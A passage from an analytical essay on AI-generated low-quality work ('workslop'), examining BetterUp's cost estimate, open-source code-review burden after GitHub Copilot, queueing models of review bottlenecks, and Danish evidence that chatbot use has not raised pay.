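The wording of the question matters more. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) noted that the question did not use the word "workslop", which avoids one kind of bias. *Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) quotes the question in full. It asked about work that the respondent believed was AI-generated and that looked complete but was unhelpful, low in quality "and/or seems like the sender didn't put in enough effort". Because of the "and/or", a useful report could count as workslop if the sender didn't seem to have tried hard enough.

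### How BetterUp got to $9 million

The cost estimate is a short multiplication:

$186 a month × 41% of staff × 10,000 staff × 12 months ≈ $9.2 million a year

*Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) gives the 41% as the share of respondents who could recall a specific incident that affected their work. The $186 is based on the time respondents said they had lost and the salaries they reported, according to Fortune (2025). It applies only to people who had received workslop, although several accounts, including one of BetterUp's own, describe it as a cost per employee. If every employee lost $186 a month, the total would be $22.3 million. Averaged over the whole staff, the loss is about $76 each a month.

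The $186 is hard to reconcile with the survey's other figures. According to Collins, the survey asked how much time people had spent on workslop over the past month. If 1 hour 56 minutes is the total for the month, $186 implies pay of $96 an hour, or about $200,000 a year, which is far too high for ordinary desk workers. If it is the time for one incident, as BetterUp says, and people earn $40 an hour, $186 covers about 4.65 hours, or 2.4 incidents a month. But if 2.4 incidents were 15.4% of the work a person received, that person would receive only about 16 pieces of work a month, and most office workers get more than that in a day. Respondents may have counted every email when estimating the percentage but only the worst documents when estimating the time.

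Even if the estimate is right, it is a fairly small share of working time. At $40 an hour, $76 is just under two hours a month, or 1.1% of a full-time job. In the GenAI Adoption Tracker, the time workers said they saved with generative AI came to 2.2% of all work hours. The two surveys covered different people at different times, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that reported losses are about half as large as reported savings.

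### What the work would have cost without AI

The $9 million counts all the time recipients spent on workslop, including time they would have spent anyway. If a colleague had written the same report without AI, the recipients would still have had to read it and might have had to correct it.

BetterUp estimates that an incident takes about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI, or about a sixth of the 1 hour 56 minutes. Study co-author Alex Liebscher gave the figure to Jacobs, who was writing for the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA. The table applies this estimate to the company of 10,000 people, assuming an hour of the sender's time costs as much as an hour of the recipient's.

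| What the estimate counts | Net loss per incident | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| All the recipient's time | 116 minutes | $9.2 million |
| Only the extra time due to AI | 20 minutes | $1.6 million |
| Extra time, if the sender saved 20 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Extra time, if the sender saved an hour | −40 minutes | gain of $3.2 million |

If the recipient lost 20 minutes and AI saved the sender more than that, the two people together saved time, even though the recipient was right to be annoyed. With three such recipients, the sender would have to save more than an hour.

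BetterUp's own page words the comparison slightly differently, as 20 minutes longer "than if the sender had done the work themselves". This could mean that the sender would have needed about an hour and a half to do the work properly, and the recipient took 20 minutes more than that to repair it. The 20 minutes would then already account for most of the time the sender saved, and the two people together would have lost at least 20 minutes. Under either reading, the net loss is much closer to 20 minutes than to two hours. That estimate is also a guess, because respondents had to imagine how long they would have spent on a document that nobody wrote.

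Collins makes a broader version of this objection. He has received plenty of bad work from people who wrote it without AI, and thinks those who send AI slop would mostly have sent slop anyway. That seems right for a weekly report that somebody has to write, but less convincing for documents that exist only because AI made them quick to produce, since the recipient would otherwise not have received them.

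He also points out that the survey asked about bad AI work but not good. A manager who gets one useless slide deck and five clear summaries in a month would report only the slide deck. BetterUp's later research gives some idea of the benefits this leaves out. In *Workslop*, its 2026 article for Canadian managers, 84% of the leaders surveyed said AI saved them time, on average 6.5 hours a week. That is about 28 hours a month, while $186 would pay for about four and a half. People may well exaggerate both figures, but there is no obvious reason to believe one and ignore the other.

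Colleagues can also gain time, because each question a person puts to a chatbot instead of a colleague spares the colleague an interruption. No survey of received documents would detect this gain. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) describes an experiment in which 248 knowledge workers read short descriptions of work situations and rated how they would respond. They were less inclined to ask colleagues for help when the work involved AI, especially for brainstorming, though the experiment measured only what they said they would do. The researchers consider it a loss when people ask each other for less help, because asking is part of how people at work get to know each other.

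### Memory, guesswork and a company with something to sell

The incidents described were probably worse than average. Respondents were recalling a whole month, and a document that took up an afternoon is easier to remember than one they skimmed for 30 seconds and deleted.

Respondents were also guessing whether a colleague had used AI. Some will have blamed AI for writing that was merely dull. Others will have missed AI-written work that sounded good but was wrong, as graders did in the consulting experiment. The survey can't include mistakes that recipients didn't notice, some of which are expensive. Collins also notes that about 10% of respondents said receiving workslop made the sender seem more creative, capable and intelligent, which suggests that some people answered carelessly.

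The figures on sending are more reliable in one respect, because people know whether they used AI themselves. According to Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, one in ten respondents said that at least half of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. People rarely exaggerate their own bad behaviour in surveys, so workslop is probably common.

BetterUp sells coaching, and its chief executive, Alexi Robichaux, is an author of the follow-up article. In its summary, the company calls the $9 million "a floor, not a ceiling" because it leaves out damaged relationships and staff turnover. It doesn't mention that the figure also leaves out everything the senders saved. It recommends more trust within teams and more confidence with AI, and offers its own services to develop both. This commercial interest doesn't mean that respondents' answers are wrong,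 and one of the main researchers is a Stanford professor. But it may help explain why the headline was the $9 million rather than the 20 minutes.

Damaged relationships could also create more work. Afterwards, 42% of recipients said they found the sender less trustworthy, and about a third were less willing to work with that person again. Someone who trusts a colleague less will probably check that colleague's next report more carefully, including the parts that are fine.

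The 2026 follow-up does little to settle how large the problem is. Between September 2025 and March 2026, BetterUp and Stanford surveyed nearly 2,300 workers and leaders in the United States, Canada and Britain. Among Canadian desk workers, 44% had received workslop in the past month and 55% admitted sending it. These shares are slightly higher than the American ones, but they come from a different country, so they don't show that the problem is growing. BetterUp estimates that workslop costs a company of 10,000 people over 12 million Canadian dollars a year. That is about 9 million US dollars, so it may be the old estimate converted.

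### Open-source projects after GitHub Copilot

Software projects record who wrote and who checked each change, so researchers can study how work passes between colleagues without relying on anyone's memory. In an open-source project, anyone may read the code and propose a change by submitting a *pull request*. Experienced members review it, ask for corrections and decide whether to accept it. A *commit* is a batch of edits that a programmer saves to the project's history.

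In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of releasing GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code (not the Copilot in Microsoft's office programs). GitHub released a limited preview in June 2021 that officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers used a difference-in-differences method to compare these with seven languages that the preview did not support, such as Java and C++. Their data covered 2,755 Microsoft-owned projects and 1,699 contributors over the year before the release and the year after it.

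Projects in the supported languages gained 17.7% more lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests than expected from the comparison. Pull requests also needed slightly more revision, with 2.4% more commits per pull request after submission. The person who proposed a change usually makes the revisions, so only part of that extra work falls on reviewers.

The changes differed greatly between contributors. This table shows the study's estimates, converted to percentages, with contributors grouped by how many commits they had made before the release.

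| Contributors | Commits | Pull requests submitted | Reviews of others' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +43.5% | +17.7% | +1.0% |
| Second quarter | +11.8% | +7.9% | +1.2% |
| Third quarter | −3.7% | +3.8% | −0.7% |
| Most active quarter ("core") | −19.3% | +6.7% | +6.5% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that AI helped less experienced people submit more code, and that core contributors had to spend their time checking that code instead of writing their own. This is what one would expect if AI users pass work to experts, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

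The paper wrongly reports that core contributors' commits fell by 42.9% compared with everyone else's. The estimate is −0.357 on a logarithmic scale, and e^−0.357 is about 0.70, so the relative fall is 30%. (An *increase* of 0.357 would be 42.9%.) Other contributors' commits had risen, so core contributors' own commits fell by less than that, by 19%, which is the figure in the paper's summary.

The increase in reviewing is uncertain, with a plausible range from a 1% decrease to a 14% increase. If Copilot had no effect, a difference this large would appear by chance about 9% of the time. There is better evidence that core contributors reviewed code in more projects than before, an increase of about 5%.

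Even if the estimate is right, the extra reviewing is too small to explain the lost commits. Xu and colleagues calculate that a core contributor did about ten more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits, so each extra review would have had to displace about 16 commits. The study's results also show no drop in the number of pull requests core contributors submitted, although its discussion section gives a fall of nine a year. They may have done a similar amount of work but saved it in fewer, larger commits.

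As with the consultants in the GPT-4 experiment, chance may explain part of the pattern. Xu and colleagues sorted contributors by their activity before the release, so those who had just had an unusually busy year would tend to make fewer commits afterwards even without Copilot. Comparing them with equally busy people in languages Copilot didn't support would correct for this. But in the published equation, core contributors can differ from other people only in the supported languages, so the study doesn't seem to make that comparison. This kind of chance would not explain an increase in reviewing.

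Xu and colleagues also couldn't observe who used Copilot. During the preview, access was largely limited to employees of Microsoft and GitHub and to people who ran popular projects, so the least active contributors may not have had it. Copilot could complete a few lines of code in 2021, while agents in 2026 can write and submit an entire pull request.

### Newer records of reviewing and rejected code

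More recent records also suggest that AI-written code takes more checking, though the difference per change is modest. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. If a typical change took five hours to write and one hour to review, 12% more reviewing would add about seven minutes. If AI saved the author an hour, the change would still take much less time overall. But if AI also led people to submit twice as many changes, total review time would more than double.

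The worst submissions are still rare in most projects. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular open-source projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled as AI slop or something similar. They found 1,786 by the end of July 2026, in only 76 projects, and two of those projects accounted for 42% of them. The monthly number had rarely exceeded five before September 2025 but was above 300 from May to July 2026.

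Most of these pull requests took little time to deal with. The typical one added 33 lines of code and received one comment, and projects usually closed them within three days. Open-source maintainers can also close a stranger's pull request without explanation, which is harder to do with a report from one's manager. The real number of such pull requests must be higher, since many projects reject bad code without labeling it.

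The burden has been large enough to change how a few projects work. Xu and colleagues mention that cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws in January 2026 because AI-generated reports were taking up so much of its reviewers' time. Even correct reports can be a burden. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes et al., 2026) discusses reports that identified real problems but ran to hundreds of repetitive lines. Daniel Stenberg, who leads cURL, doesn't count such reports as slop, because the problems are real, but Baltes et al. do, because the extra length takes up reviewers' time without helping them judge the problem. In terms of the net-gain sum, both have a point, since a report can be worth having and still take far longer to read than it should.

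### What reviewers say about the extra checking

For *The Fast and Spurious*, Afroz, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 415 software practitioners recruited through open-source communities. One complained that colleagues who generate code and documents with AI are "(accidentally but carelessly) sabotaging our work", because they save time while everyone else spends far more correcting the results. Another resented a co-worker because reviewing her document had probably taken longer than producing it.

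The survey's numbers are less dramatic. Among frequent AI users, 25.1% said they did more code reviews, compared with 9.8% of people who used AI less. Afroz and colleagues emphasise that 84.3% of frequent users said AI had not reduced their reviewing time, but this includes everyone whose reviewing time had stayed the same, so it doesn't show that AI increased it. The frequent users also reported writing more code and finishing more tasks, so many of those doing extra reviews were probably also creating them for others.

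Feng, Afroz and Sarma (2026), in *From Gains to Strains*, report similar complaints from 442 developers and write that "reviewers inherit the burden" of checking quality and cutting excess text. The two papers almost certainly analyse the same survey, so they are not independent evidence. Both started from 688 responses from 56 open-source communities, and they share several quotations.

*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes et al., 2026) groups 1,154 developer posts from Reddit and Hacker News by theme. One team had 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. If each pull request took half an hour to review, a figure chosen only for illustration, every reviewer would spend two and a half hours a day on them. But the researchers looked only at discussions in which people used the phrase "AI slop", and developers who are happy with their colleagues' AI-assisted code have little reason to join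 those.

A reviewer's workload seems to depend heavily on what the sender did first. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with experience of code review in 31 countries. Respondents were willing to review an AI-written change if it was limited in scope, if the sender had explained the reason for it and tested it, and if somebody would answer questions and maintain the code later. Otherwise, the reviewer has to work out what the change is for and whether it is safe. The sender could usually have done this with less effort, as in the earlier example of the unchecked report.

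AI users do some of the checking themselves. For *The Illusion of Relief* (2026), Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues surveyed 44 practitioners at nine software organisations. More than half estimated that AI saved them at least four hours a week, and 36% said that going back and forth with it too often created additional checking. About half said experts reviewed AI outputs individually. The researchers say they cannot tell whether total mental work rose or fell.

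### How large the burden is, and how to measure it

On average, AI users probably still save more time than their colleagues spend on the work passed to them. In the most alarming survey estimate, that work takes up about 1% of working hours, or about 0.2% after subtracting the time recipients would have spent anyway. Records from software projects show a few percent more revision and about an eighth more review rounds, while people typically estimate that AI saves them hours per week. These estimates are weak, and most describe tools from before AI agents became common. In Faros AI's logs from 2026, reviewing time grew several times faster than output per developer, which suggests that the balance in software may be getting worse.

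Some people also receive much more of this extra work than the average. Managers receive more workslop than their staff, and a handful of projects receive most of the rejected code. A company can easily absorb a loss of two minutes a day per employee, but if the same total falls on the three people who have to approve everything, they may hold up everyone else's work.

A simpler version of the experiment proposed earlier for comparing strong and weak workers would be a good way to measure the total burden. It would still randomly assign whole teams and have their work judged independently, but it would need only two groups of teams. The Microsoft Copilot trial assigned the tool to individuals, so it could not measure the effects of a whole office using it. Since most office workers now use some AI, the most useful comparison would probably be between teams that get agents immediately and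 teams that keep ordinary chatbots for another six months.

For a few randomly chosen days each month, everyone would report how long they spent reading, correcting and answering work from each colleague. They would count all such work, so they wouldn't have to guess whether AI was involved. The researchers would also need to survey people outside the teams who receive the teams' documents, because what helps a sales team may create extra work for the legal department. In Denmark, even some workers who had never used a chatbot had new AI-related duties.

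The trial would have to be large. The headline estimate of 1.1% of working hours is about 26 minutes a week per person. Suppose that the average time spent on colleagues' work varies between teams with a standard deviation of two hours a week. A common rule of thumb for the number of teams needed in each group is

16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)² = 16 × (120 ÷ 26)² ≈ 340

With ten people per team, the two groups would have about 6,800 people in total, slightly fewer than the Copilot trial had. Detecting the smaller effect, based on Liebscher's 20 minutes, would take more than 30 times as many teams, unless the researchers also measured each team before the trial to remove some of the variation. A burden that small would matter little to most companies, so a trial of 6,800 people would be enough to show whether they have a serious problem.

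## Why faster tasks can slow down an organisation

When only a few people can approve work, a report that took two days to write may take an hour with AI and then wait a week for approval. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the most a process can gain from speeding up one step. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains how the whole process can become slower.

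### The limit on what faster drafting can save

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented his argument in 1967 to show how little a computer gains when only part of a program runs faster. Speeding up one step can save at most the time that step used to take. If a report takes ten days, three of them for drafting, then instant drafting still leaves seven days of research, review and approval. The whole process gets 30% shorter at most. In general,

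share of the original time that remains = (1 − p) + p / s

where p is the share of the time that the faster step used to take, and s is how many times faster it has become. With p at 30%, doubling the drafting speed saves 15% of the total, and drafting ten times as fast saves 27%.

The 30% is realistic for software. The consultancy Bain (2025) estimated that writing and testing code takes 25 to 35% of the time from first idea to product launch. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* followed more than 100,000 developers through several generations of AI tools. With autonomous agents, the developers made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases of finished software. If they were writing code 2.8 times as fast, and Bain's estimate is right, Amdahl's law would predict 19 to 29% more finished software. The close match is partly luck, since a commit isn't a fixed amount of work, but it suggests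 the gap between commits and releases is about what we should expect.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI-assisted work, contrasts it with Gustafson's law of 1988, which describes people using extra computing power to do more work instead of finishing sooner. A company could similarly use AI to write many more routine reports in the same time. But if one editor has to approve every report and can only review five a week, the rest will have to wait, however quickly the company produces them.

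### How waits can grow while the average task gets shorter

Bartolucci and Vivo model an organisation as a single queue of tasks that need human attention. Tasks arrive at random times, and the *arrival rate* is the average number per hour. A person can do a task by hand or review an AI draft of it. The human time for an AI-assisted task is the review time plus any *rework*, the time spent repairing errors that the review missed.

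*Utilisation* is the arrival rate multiplied by the average human time per task, or the share of the time that the team is busy. If a task arrives every two hours on average and takes an hour, utilisation is 50%. At 100% or more, the team can never catch up. Below that, a team that supplies one hour of work per hour keeps each task waiting for an average of

W = (arrival rate × average squared task time) / (2 × (1 − utilisation))

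before anyone starts on it. The squaring gives long tasks far more weight. One eight-hour task counts for 64 in the sum, while eight one-hour tasks count for 8 between them. New tasks are more likely to arrive during a long task than during a short one, and they then have longer to wait.

Suppose that half of the manual tasks take 30 minutes and half take 90. The average is one hour, and the average squared time is 1.25. With 0.5 arrivals an hour, the wait is

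0.5 × 1.25 / (2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.63 hours

With AI, each draft needs 0.3 hours of review, and 5% of tasks come back with an error that takes eight hours to repair. The average human time falls to 0.3 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.7 hours, a saving of 30%. But the average squared time rises to 0.95 × 0.3² + 0.05 × 8.3² = 3.53, and the wait becomes

0.5 × 3.53 / (2 × 0.65) ≈ 1.36 hours

Tasks therefore take less work but wait more than twice as long on average. More of them start immediately, because the team is now free 65% of the time instead of 50%. But those that have to wait spend an average of 3.9 hours in the queue, up from 1.25, because many are stuck behind a long repair.

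| Arrivals per hour | Wait by hand (hours) | Wait with AI (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.36 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 1.2 | Grows without limit | 13.2 |

At 0.9 arrivals an hour, AI shortens the wait. The manual team is busy 90% of the time and has almost no slack, so saving 30% of its work helps a great deal. The two methods give equal waits at about 0.86 arrivals an hour. In this example, AI makes waits longer for teams with time to spare and shorter for teams close to their limit.

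AI may also raise the arrival rate, because people submit more when drafts are easy to produce. If a team that used to receive 0.9 tasks an hour now receives 1.2, the wait rises from 5.6 hours without AI to about 13 hours with it. The team also finishes a third more tasks, so a manager who counts completed tasks would see a success even though customers wait more than twice as long.

These inputs are hypothetical, and Bartolucci and Vivo did not fit their model to data from any firm. The model shows that shorter tasks and longer waits *can* occur together, but not how often they do. There are signs of longer waits in software. *Bain Technology Report 2025*, an article by Faros, which sells software analytics, reports that the median time in review rose by 441% while the number of coding tasks per team rose by 210%. The increase in review time could come from the number of changes alone, without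 any unusually long repairs.

### Why busy reviewers check less

A reviewer with a long queue has a good reason to check less, because every hour spent on one draft keeps the others waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo derive a rule for a reviewer who wants to minimise the combined cost of delays and missed errors. It is worth checking a draft only if its chance of containing an error is above

threshold = θ / (κ × K)

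Here θ is the cost of delay per hour of reviewing, K is the cost of a missed error, and κ measures how quickly reviewing finds errors.

Suppose a missed error costs $1,000 and κ is 2, so an hour of review catches about 86% of errors. When the queue is short and an hour of review delays other work at a cost of $100, the threshold is 5%. If a longer queue raises that cost to $400, the threshold rises to 20%, and a draft with a 15% chance of error goes through unchecked. A draft with a 30% chance of error gets 12 minutes of review instead of 54, which leaves a 20% chance of error instead of 5%.

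Busy periods may also bring riskier work, such as unusual cases at the end of a quarter. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's numerical examples, a shift towards riskier drafts raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%, so reviewers let more doubtful work through just as it becomes more common.

Reviewers who follow this rule are making the best of too little time, but the rule assumes they care equally about delays and errors. A reviewer whose boss complains about delays, and who never hears about the errors, will check even less, while one who could lose a professional licence over an error will probably check more and let the queue grow.

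*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the engineers had nearly reached that goal, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, and automated review came to cover more changes than human review.

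The lighter checking had no obvious effect on quality, since engineers did not undo or fix a larger share of changes afterwards. They may have skipped checks mostly on safe changes, as the rule recommends, or the automated reviewers may have caught the problems that people no longer looked for. The data would not yet include errors that take a year to surface.

### When AI can relieve an overloaded team

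At 1.2 arrivals an hour, the manual team in the example receives 72 minutes of work every hour, so its backlog keeps growing. AI reduces this to about 50 minutes, which the team can handle. It has this effect only if

review time + chance of a missed error × repair time < time to do the task by hand

In the example, the left side is 0.7 hours and the right side is one hour. The comparison doesn't depend on how quickly AI writes the draft. If repairs took 14 hours instead of eight, the left side would also be one hour, and AI would give no relief even if it wrote every draft in a second.

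To keep up when 1.2 tasks arrive an hour, the team would also have to use AI for more than 56% of them. At about 1.43 tasks an hour, it would be overloaded even if it used AI for all of them.

Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI will look better than it is if the repairs fall on customers or another department. Suppose the team in the example passed all its repairs to the legal department. The team would record only 18 minutes of work per task, and with 1.2 tasks arriving an hour, the average wait would drop from 13 hours to five minutes. The legal department would receive 29 minutes of repair work every hour.

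### The mental cost of checking

The model treats an hour of review like an hour of any other work, but reviewing may be harder to do well. In *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a Georgia Tech researcher who studies how people work with automated systems, describes why. Someone writing a report usually knows when it is good enough, but someone checking it has trouble knowing when to stop, because they don't know whether it contains an error or what the error would look like.

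If the reviewer finds an error, the correction needs checking too. If there is none, the reviewer has nothing to show for the time and is tempted to check the next report less carefully. Clear, fluent writing also makes a claim seem more believable. Feigh compares the problem to airport security, where screeners are more likely to miss a rare threat than a common one.

People also remain responsible for work they only partly did. In a survey of 377 software engineers and engineering leaders, only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones (reported in Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

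Feigh acknowledges that research has not established a universal verification "tax" on AI use, and some of her evidence is weaker than she suggests. She says METR's early-2025 trial showed that developers took longer once a verification step was included, but the trial only compared tasks done with and without AI. She also says the consultants who got worse answers with GPT-4 were working outside their expertise, when in fact the task was beyond GPT-4's abilities.

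Supervising several AI tools at once may add to the strain. According to George Mason University's *AI and the Rise of Cognitive Overload* (2026), some employees in the Boston Consulting Group survey that linked close supervision of AI to fatigue also reported headaches and slower decisions. Suppose tiredness in the worked example lengthened each review from 18 to 24 minutes and raised the share of missed errors from 5% to 7%. The average task would then take 0.96 hours of human time, almost as long as doing it by hand. With 0.5 tasks arriving an hour, the wait would rise from 1.36 hours to about 2.4.

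In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang (2026) expect that if the strain drives experts to resign, companies will replace some of them with junior staff who trust AI more and approve its work quickly. Reviews would then take less time, but more errors would get through.

### What happens with several reviewers

In *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), another queueing model, several experts share the cases that AI can't handle alone. Sharing helps because a long repair occupies one person while the others continue. With two reviewers and twice as many tasks, a standard approximation puts the wait at about 21 minutes with AI and 12 minutes by hand. For one reviewer at the same utilisation, the waits are 81 and 38 minutes. AI still makes the wait longer, but by nine minutes instead of 43. This works only if the reviewers can do each other's work, and often nobody else can do the work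 of a company's only security expert.

The order in which people do the work matters even more. The formula treats review and repair as one uninterrupted job, so an eight-hour repair holds up everything behind it. In practice, many errors surface later, and a reviewer can put a repair aside to look at a new draft. If reviewers always do this, standard queueing formulas give a very different result for the team in the example:

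| Arrivals per hour | Average wait for a new draft | Average time to finish a repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 minutes | 11 hours |
| 1.2 | 5 minutes | 32 hours |

Much of the long wait in the original example therefore comes from doing repairs without interruption. A team can keep new work moving by letting repairs wait longer. At 1.2 arrivals an hour, somebody who reports an error waits about four working days for a repair that takes one day. That may be acceptable for a typo on a website, but not for a payroll error.

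Tasks also tend to arrive in bursts instead of at random. The approximation Bartolucci and Vivo give for uneven arrivals suggests that this reduces AI's disadvantage, although they expect it to do the opposite. If the gaps between arrivals have twice the variance assumed in the example, the wait at 0.5 arrivals an hour rises from 0.63 to 1.13 hours by hand and from 1.36 to 1.55 hours with AI. The manual team's wait grows more because its average task takes longer, so a burst takes longer to clear.

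### How better models and automated checks change the result

The example assumes that 5% of tasks come back and each repair takes eight hours. Better models could lower both numbers, and automated checks could catch some errors before a person sees the draft. The table shows the effects of several possible changes, again assuming each repair is done in one go.

| Change to the example | Human time per task (hours) | Wait at 0.5 arrivals (hours) | Wait at 1.2 arrivals (hours) |
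|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.70 | 1.36 | 13.2 |
| Half as many missed errors | 0.50 | 0.60 | 2.7 |
| Repairs take half as long | 0.50 | 0.34 | 1.5 |
| Automated checks halve missed errors but add 6 minutes of reading | 0.60 | 0.69 | 4.1 |
| No human review, and twice as many errors | 0.80 | 2.67 | 96 |

Halving the number of missed errors makes the AI team slightly faster than the manual one, even when there is plenty of slack. Halving the length of repairs saves the same human time but shortens the wait more, because long repairs cause most of the delay. A model that makes fewer mistakes that take long to repair would therefore help more than one that makes fewer small mistakes, even if both saved the same number of hours.

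When AI makes fewer errors, the errors that reviewers miss may not fall as quickly, because reviewers become less alert when errors are rare. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error and reviewers catch half of those, so 5% of drafts go out with an error. If a better model makes errors in only 4% of drafts, but reviewers now catch only a quarter of them, 3% of drafts go out with an error. The model's error rate has fallen by 60%, but the rate of missed errors has fallen by only 40%.

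Missed errors can also make later work harder. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), which simulates teams of people and AI agents, assumes that agents need human help more often as flaws build up in the code. Under that assumption, a team that skips checks to clear its current queue will get more requests for help later.

Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers who measured the gap between commits and releases expect better AI to ease the human bottlenecks. Automated reviewers are already common, but the evidence that they relieve people is weak so far. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers, 82% of whom had used AI for reviewing. The researchers found no support for the idea that using AI this way eliminates the difficulty of handling more code. But interviews suggested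 that developers with too much to review are more likely to use AI, which would hide some of the benefit.

Automated reviewers also produce comments that somebody has to consider. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites research in which about 60 to 70% of AI-generated review comments remained unresolved. An unresolved comment may be correct, but if a developer reads it and does nothing, it has lengthened the review without preventing an error.

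An automated check is also less useful if it has the same blind spots as the AI that did the work. An agent that misunderstood what a customer wanted when it wrote the code may well misunderstand it again during the review. In the survey Kerner covers, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code those same agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

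In some cases, a company may do better to remove human review. In the model, more review always means fewer missed errors, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites evidence that unstructured human review of a stronger AI system makes the results worse. A reviewer who knows less than the AI may replace correct answers with wrong ones. If review in the example caught nothing, so that 5% of tasks came back with or without it, dropping it would cut the wait at 1.2 arrivals an hour from 13.2 hours to 3.7. But if dropping it doubled the errors, the wait would rise to 96 hours, as in the last row of the table. To know which result to expect, a company would need to know how many errors its reviewers catch.

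## Who is paid for the gains: wages and jobs

A team that saves time, even after counting the time spent checking and waiting, may not be paid any more for it. Employers set most people's pay, and they don't automatically raise it when someone gets faster. The most detailed evidence comes from Denmark, where workers who used chatbots had no measurable gain in pay by the end of 2024. The evidence on jobs is newer and less settled, but some of it suggests that firms are hiring fewer people for office work, especially young people.

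### Why higher output need not mean higher pay

To keep a worker, an employer has to match what others would offer. If the worker is worth more than that, the two sides bargain over the difference:

pay = best outside offer + s × (worth to the employer − best outside offer)

Here s is the share the worker gets of the difference between her value to the firm and her best outside offer. Suppose an analyst is worth $100,000 a year to her firm, her best outside offer is $80,000 and s is 10%. She earns $82,000. AI then lets her do 10% more work.

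| Situation | Worth to her firm | Best outside offer | Pay | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100,000 | $80,000 | $82,000 | |
| Other firms also want her AI skills | $110,000 | $90,000 | $92,000 | 100% |
| The tool works only with her firm's data | $110,000 | $80,000 | $83,000 | 10% |
| Everyone has the tool, and prices fall by 9% | $100,000 | $80,000 | $82,000 | 0% |

An analyst gets the whole gain from a skill she can take anywhere, because it raises her outside offer, but only a tenth of the gain from a system her firm built, because it makes her more valuable only there. If every analyst can do 10% more, her skill is no longer scarce. Firms competing for clients may then cut prices until the larger amount of analysis brings in about the same money as before, so the clients get the gain. The analyst benefits only as a customer, if other things she buys get cheaper in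 the same way.

The formula leaves out gains that she hides from her firm or takes as easier work. Payroll records would show neither.

Saved time can also be worth very little, as when a clerk finishes letters 20 minutes sooner but the office has nothing else for the clerk to do. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, suggest this as one reason why pay might not rise, especially where employers haven't adapted the work to the tool. They also cite estimates showing that, even before chatbots, workers didn't normally receive the full value of productivity gains in their pay. Swedish workers got about 26% of gains specific to themselves and 10% of gains specific to their firm. Other estimates for firm-level gains range from 5% to 15%.

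### The pay of Danish chatbot users

That 2025 paper was the first version of the Danish study, cited earlier in its 2026 version. Denmark suits this kind of research because the national statistics office can send a survey to anyone's digital mailbox and match the answers to monthly tax records of pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful: teaching, journalism, law, accounting, software development, marketing, human resources, financial advice, clerical work, customer support and IT support. They invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024. About 25,000 answered each time, and the 2024 answers came from 7,000 workplaces.

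Chatbot users earned about 9% more than similar non-users if their employer encouraged AI use and 4% more if it did not, but the gaps were just as large before ChatGPT existed. Economists had a similar debate about computers in the 1990s, when one study found that people who used a computer at work earned more and another found the same for people who used a pencil.

To remove this head start, Humlum and Vestergaard compared how users' and non-users' earnings and recorded hours changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They found no difference up to December 2024, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. For someone earning $60,000, a 2% change in pay is $1,200 a year.

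Neither heavier use nor employer support made a difference to pay. Daily users did no better than others, and neither did people who said AI saved them more than an hour a day or gave them new tasks. Where firms encouraged AI, supplied a company chatbot and offered training, 93% of workers had used a chatbot at work, compared with 41% where firms did none of these things, but pay had not risen at the supportive firms either. Among users, 97.7% said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

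Several possible explanations don't fit well. Rigid pay scales might explain the result for teachers, but developers and marketing staff negotiate individually, and their pay didn't respond either. If people were hiding their AI use, pay should still have risen where employers encouraged it, but it didn't. In some economic models, a firm shares its gains with all its staff, so comparing users with their colleagues would miss the effect. But total pay at workplaces that encouraged AI had not grown faster than elsewhere. Workers may have valued easier work instead of money, although in the 2025 version greater job satisfaction was the benefit users reported least often. They may also have overestimated the time they saved, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

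The payroll result does not settle how much of the gain reached workers. In the 2025 version, users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their work hours. If all of that had gone into pay, pay would have risen by nearly 3%, which the payroll records rule out. If half had, pay would have risen by 1.4%, which is too small for the 2026 estimates to detect. The 2025 version used records up to June 2024 and found a tighter upper limit of 1%, but even that allows about a third of the savings to have gone into pay.

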